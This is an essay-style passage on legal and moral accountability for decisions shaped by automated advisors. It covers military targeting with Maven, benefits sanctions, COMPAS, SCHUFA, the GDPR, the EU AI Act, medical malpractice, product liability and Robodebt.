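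In mid-October Bloomberg reported that advisers to the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff that the Minab school report would not be released until after 3 November at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) adds that it had been almost finished for months. The Pentagon had still not published it on 23 October. There may be good reasons to keep some intelligence secret, but the government could answer the parents' basic question of how a school became a target without publishing the whole file.

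### "A human made the final decision"

On 23 October, the retired US general David Petraeus said that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since the US military maintains that commanders always make it. This is a good answer to the fear that Maven launched the missiles by itself.

Saying that a human made the final decision is a poor answer to who is to blame. That was true in all four versions of the benefits sanction, including the one in which the officer had ninety seconds and could not realistically refuse. What the human decided also matters. If the accounts of outdated data are correct, the commander approved an attack on what the file described as a military building, and nobody decided to attack a school. The commander could explain to the parents why a Revolutionary Guard compound was a target, but not why their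 children's classroom counted as part of it.

Petraeus's reply would be more persuasive with evidence about how long commanders spend on each Maven recommendation, whether they can see how old the information is, and how often they reject one. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, warned in Albergotti's article of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review". A commander whose staff have stopped checking the recommendations still makes the final decision, but the commander's approval adds little protection for civilians.

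Governments addressed part of this problem in 2019, when the parties to a UN treaty on conventional weapons adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One requires humans to remain responsible for decisions to use weapons systems, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principles are not legally binding, and they mainly concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves. It is debatable whether they cover a planning system like Maven, which leaves the attack to people. But the reasoning applies at least as well to an advisory system, because a person could always have rejected its advice.

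The principle rules out telling the parents that the software alone was to blame. It doesn't identify which human was to blame, or guarantee that anybody was. A government could comply by naming the officer who approved the strike, even if that officer had a misleading file and little time. This would create the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. The principle offers some protection against this because, under it, states should consider human responsibility across a weapons system's whole life cycle. For Minab, that would include the officials who let the database become outdated and the people who decided how many targets each reviewer had to check.

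## Whom does the law hold liable for an advised decision?

A benefits claimant can sue the department over her sanction, and perhaps the officer or the supplier, but not the program that recommended it. Legislators could change this, because the law has never limited legal standing to humans.

### Legal persons that are not human

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in law, for example by owning property, signing contracts and defending a lawsuit. Companies have had this status for centuries. Indian courts treat Hindu deities as the owners of temple property, and in 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, with human guardians to act for it. The river has this status even though it cannot feel guilt. A legislature could therefore make a machine a legal person if it judged the status useful, without first deciding whether the machine can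 be morally responsible.

In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated robots should eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. This would help a victim who cannot show which of several people was at fault, because the victim could claim against the robot itself. The resolution also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

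Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the main case against legal personality for machines in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accept that lawmakers could grant it, since legal personality is a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can give to anything. But they think the grant should serve human interests, and they expect it to harm those interests instead. A robot would own only what somebody gave it, so a firm could assign its riskiest work to a robot with almost no money, keep the profits and leave victims to sue the robot.

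Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, a body that governments created to stabilise the price of tin by buying and selling it. The council ran out of money in 1985 with enormous debts. Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that it was a legal person separate from its member states, so its creditors could not make those states pay.

A supporter of electronic persons can reply that people also use companies to avoid liability, and that the law deals with this. Legislators could require every electronic person to carry insurance. But the victim's protection would then come from the insurance, and legislators could provide the same protection by requiring owners to insure their robots, as owners already insure cars. In October 2020 the European Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

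Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare that AI systems are not sentient. These measures keep AI systems from being defendants but don't help a court decide which people are liable.

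Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that it caused the plaintiff's alleged harm autonomously. They may still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The maker of Matthias's lift could therefore not argue that the lift acted autonomously, but could still argue that nobody could have predicted what it would learn, which is the central claim in Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap.

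AB 316 matters less for automated advisors. A supplier whose software only recommends has a more tempting defence, that a human made the decision. The statute allows that defence because it lets defendants present evidence of other people's fault.

### When is advice the real decision?

Courts have had to say how much a person can rely on a score before the score effectively determines the decision. The best-known American ruling is *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin case about a sentence that followed a COMPAS score. Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and COMPAS rated him a high risk. The judge cited the rating as one reason for refusing probation but later said the sentence would have been the same without it.

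Loomis complained that he could not check the formula because its developer kept it secret, that his score was based on other people's behaviour, and that the formula took account of his sex. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider a risk score but may not use it to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must explain which other factors support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must also include a warning to the judge about its limits, including that the formula is secret and that the scores describe groups. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's failure to understand COMPAS had been a significant problem.

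The Court of Justice of the European Union gave a different kind of answer in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only roughly, called the details a trade secret, and said that the lender made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always leads banks to refuse a consumer loan.

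The EU court held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the law would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant could demand an explanation from the lender, who doesn't know how the score was calculated, but not from the agency, which does. In a second case, decided in February 2025, a company had refused someone a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that people refused in this way are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that handing over a complicated formula isn't enough.

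The Wisconsin court wanted to know whether the judge had independent reasons, and it largely took the judge's word for it. The EU court looked at what lenders do across many cases. Its approach is harder to evade, since anyone can write down a second reason. But the frequency with which people follow advice can also mislead, as the Dane County trial showed when most of the judge's decisions matched a recommendation that the judge had not seen. Suppose a benefits department tests two officers by hiding the software's recommendation in some of their files:

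| | Agrees with the software when its advice is hidden | Agrees when its advice is visible |
|---|---|---|
| First officer | 94% | 95% |
| Second officer | 50% | 75% |

A court that only counted how often each officer agreed with the software would conclude that the first officer relies on it more, although its advice hardly affects him and changes far more of the second officer's decisions. The difference between the columns is better evidence, but a court will rarely have it unless the department has run such a test.

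Even that evidence concerns officers in general rather than any one claimant's case. An officer who is almost evenly divided over a sanction may give the advice little weight and still impose the sanction because of it. He hasn't drawn strongly on the advice, and he can honestly list his own reasons. Both legal tests are best at identifying people who routinely defer to a machine, and they can miss close cases in which advice given little weight still changes the decision.

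### The right to human involvement

In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the version of the right to a human decision that Huq criticises. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

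Article 22 is weaker than it sounds. A parliament could authorise fully automated benefit sanctions if it included safeguards, and a claimant might then see a human only after losing her payments. The article also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection regulators say that an organisation cannot avoid the rule by adding a token human reviewer, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An officer who has ninety seconds for each file and whose managers punish refusals would probably fail that test. An officer who has plenty of time but signs without reading is a harder case, because he has the authority and doesn't use it.

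Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse what it recommends. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list includes software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits, so it would cover the benefits department's software if the department were in the EU.

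Lawmakers have postponed these duties, which were due to apply in August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the list, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. A listed system already on the market before the 2027 date is exempt unless somebody substantially modifies it, but one meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A department that installed its software last year may have more than three years to prepare.

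Article 86 of the Act comes closer to what the claimant wants. It entitles a person affected by many high-risk systems to a clear explanation, from the organisation that used the system, of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The department might comply by telling her that the software recommended a sanction and that the officer gave most weight to her two-day delay in ringing. If the officer had adopted no reason of his own, the department would have to admit that to explain the decision honestly.

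### Can people do the overseeing?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that laws of this kind assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people don't have. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills. The mildest restrict only decisions that are "solely" automated, others require that staff keep their discretion, and the strictest call for "meaningful" human involvement. Few cite evidence that such oversight works, and those that mention evidence usually warn that people rely on algorithms too much.

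Green reviews the research and concludes that people cannot reliably perform any of the functions these policies give them. Because a human is nominally checking, an agency can adopt a faulty tool that it might otherwise have had to defend, so the policies provide what Green calls "a false sense of security". When the tool does harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

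The evidence on real decisions is somewhat more encouraging. Staff in Allegheny County resisted some of the wrong scores, although officials elsewhere have overridden scores in ways that made racial disparities worse. So it matters a great deal who oversees which tool, and a general rule requiring human oversight doesn't specify this.

Green's remedy is to make the institution justify the tool before using it. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm and decide better with it. The agency could not use a tool that violates fundamental rights, fits the task badly or isn't trustworthy, even with a human in charge. It would then have to publish this justification, give the public a chance to review it and obtain democratic approval for it before using the tool.

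In the benefits office, this would force the director to say why records of past sanctions are a good guide to "good cause" before anyone loses money over them. It would also make it harder to hide a harsher policy behind the software. However, a majority may willingly approve harsh treatment of benefit claimants, and a supplier's update could change the software after the vote. The procedure would produce reasons for adopting the tool but not for any particular sanction, so officers would still have to be answerable for each one. Green agrees that governments shouldn't simply abandon human oversight.

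Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, find a more basic mistake in how lawmakers add people to automated decisions. A lawmaker notices that algorithms lack some human ability, adds a human, and expects the combination to have the strengths of both. But the human may lack the time or information to use that ability, or may stop using it because the machine is there. The three law professors call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They agree about it despite disagreeing sharply about how useful algorithms are.

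They describe nine roles that a law might assign to the person, including correcting errors, taking over when the system fails, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, slowing the process down and carrying the liability. Each role requires different working conditions. The benefits officer can correct errors only if he has facts that the software lacks, and he can give reasons only if he knows why it recommended a sanction or has a view of his own. Carrying the liability requires no special conditions, so it is the easiest role to provide and the one most likely to turn him into a moral crumple zone.

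They advise stating the person's role openly and regulating the person, the machine and the organisation together, as regulators do for railways and nuclear reactors. They use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as a negative example. The final Act is better because it requires overseers to have training and authority, but it still relies on them to notice errors, interpret outputs and resist automation bias, and does not specify how many files they may have to handle in a day.

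### Doctors

In practice, liability for advised decisions matters most in medicine, because patients can be badly hurt and often sue. A doctor is liable for malpractice if the treatment fell below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably competent doctor would have done, and this harmed the patient. This standard allows for disagreement. In England, a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts isn't usually negligent just because other doctors would have acted differently. Doctors therefore have something like the officer's discretion, and if an AI recommends one accepted treatment, choosing another accepted treatment isn't negligent for that reason alone.

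The standard can change, however, and Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) says it may come to include AI. In a famous precedent, two tugs lost their barges in a 1928 storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried such radios, but an American appeals court held the owners liable in 1932, ruling that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Courts have usually deferred more to the customs of doctors than to those of tug owners. But if AI systems keep outperforming doctors at some diagnoses, a patient may one day win a malpractice case by showing that the doctor never consulted one.

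A doctor could then be at fault for ignoring the advice, or for following it when it was wrong. Mock jurors already seem to judge radiologists more harshly for rejecting an AI's correct finding. The American Medical Association, the largest association of doctors in the United States, wants others to share this risk. Its framework of 29 October 2026 gives distinct responsibilities to doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The association believes doctors should not have to protect patients from a tool's errors when they have so little control over how others built and installed it.

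Two weeks later, the AMA went further and called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended, Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. Hospitals and insurers would be responsible for harmful errors by products they require doctors to use, and AI companies would have to carry enough insurance and disclose how well their products perform. One of the AMA's examples is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which a doctor may have no way to check. That doctor is in the same position as the officer who didn't know the link to the ambulance service was broken, and it would be unfair to blame either.

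The proposal is less clear when the doctor could have checked the recommendation. If using an advisor "as intended" includes reviewing what it recommends, a doctor who signs without looking has no protection, and the proposal changes fairly little. If it doesn't include review, doctors would have less reason to look, and patients would get little from having a doctor involved. The AMA also has an obvious interest in the answer. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, favoured the opposite approach, and Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told Law360 that the Federation's principles would make the physician solely liable. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised by the emphasis on physicians and thought hospitals that buy or introduce AI badly should bear some of the liability.

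A widely used program that warns hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, illustrates Cohen's point. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it and found that it missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. A doctor could hardly discover this from the cases on one ward, but a hospital could by testing the program on its own records. Agyei (2026) discusses the same program in *Beyond the algorithm* and uses the term "accountability vacuum" for what happens when nobody has a clearly assigned duty to validate, monitor and correct a clinical system, even though plenty of law might apply.

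Developers have reasons to keep a doctor formally in charge. Bettelheim describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death after the use of a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. American law also exempts some advisory software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations. Crootof and colleagues list liability rules of this kind among the ways the law encourages companies to put a human in the loop, whether or not the human improves anything.

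Contracts can then move the cost again. An indemnification clause is a promise by one party to cover another's losses. A hospital that signs one may end up paying for a developer's mistake, and a patient who wins in court may never learn which of them paid. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's framework targets these clauses. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* notes that AI vendors may resist giving broad indemnities themselves.

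### Makers

The EU is making it easier to claim against manufacturers. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers products that reach the market after that date and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so the victim doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless, only that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely.

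Under one provision that is particularly important for automated advisors, a maker's liability to the victim is not reduced when a third party also contributed to the damage. If defective software misses a bleed and a careless radiologist accepts the result, the patient can recover in full from the maker, which may then try to get some of the money back from the hospital. A licence that leaves the final decision to doctors would be a much weaker defence than it was in Alabama.

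The word "defective" is harder to apply. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and even excellent diagnostic software will miss some bleeds. But one can compare its error rate with that of similar products. Advice about a choice between values has no such rate. If a program recommends an operation to a patient who would have preferred to live with the pain, and competent doctors would have accepted either course, it is hard to say what was wrong with the product.

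Courts have also been reluctant to treat bad advice as a defective product. An Austrian newspaper told readers with rheumatism to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The EU court ruled in 2021, under the previous directive, that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive excludes information itself but covers the software that produces it. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's bad answer is more like the newspaper column or a faulty machine.

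The directive would not help the claimant in any case, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses such as four weeks of missing benefits. She would have to appeal or show that someone was at fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate law to make fault-based claims easier when AI is involved, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

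### Paying and explaining

Strict liability helps people who suffer harm because they don't have to reconstruct what happened inside a company or an opaque model. It also gives makers a reason to be careful even if nobody ever proves that they weren't. Suppose better testing would cost a maker €200,000 and prevent three injuries, for each of which it would have to pay €100,000. The maker will do the testing to avoid paying €300,000 in compensation. If the testing would cost €400,000, the maker will save money by skipping it and paying the three victims.

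Those three people would be compensated, but nobody would have to justify the choice to them. A court would not consider whether the maker was wrong to skip the testing, because the maker would owe the same either way. This may be a good arrangement for someone who mainly needs money, such as a patient who can no longer work, but it is a poor one for someone who wants to know why a doctor exposed her to that risk, or why her father's fall didn't count. A department could insure itself against wrongful sanctions, pay every successful claimant within a week and never review how it interprets "good cause".

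Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much legal liability and moral accountability can differ. From 2015 the government used an automated system to claim that hundreds of thousands of people had been overpaid benefits. The system assumed that people had earned their annual income in equal fortnightly amounts, so it calculated debts that many did not owe. In 2021 a court approved a settlement that included A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds, which the government paid without admitting liability. People learned who had known that the method was unlawful, and who had kept it going, only when a royal commission reported in 2023.

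The law sometimes does the reverse and demands reasons from people it does not hold liable for damages. American judges are immune from damages claims over their judicial decisions, even seriously mistaken ones. Loomis could not have sued the judge who saw his score, but he could make a higher court examine the reasons for his sentence. Most benefits decisions work similarly. An official who interprets "good cause" too harshly will rarely owe the claimant anything personally, but a tribunal can ask for the reasons and replace the decision.

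A legal system can also compensate an injured person and investigate the decision through separate processes. Since 1974, New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in return they generally cannot sue for damages. Patients injured by treatment can claim under this scheme. They can also complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, who can investigate and question the doctor and the hospital and publish the findings. A patient harmed after a doctor followed a machine's advice could therefore receive compensation first and still have the Commissioner question the doctor about why they followed it.
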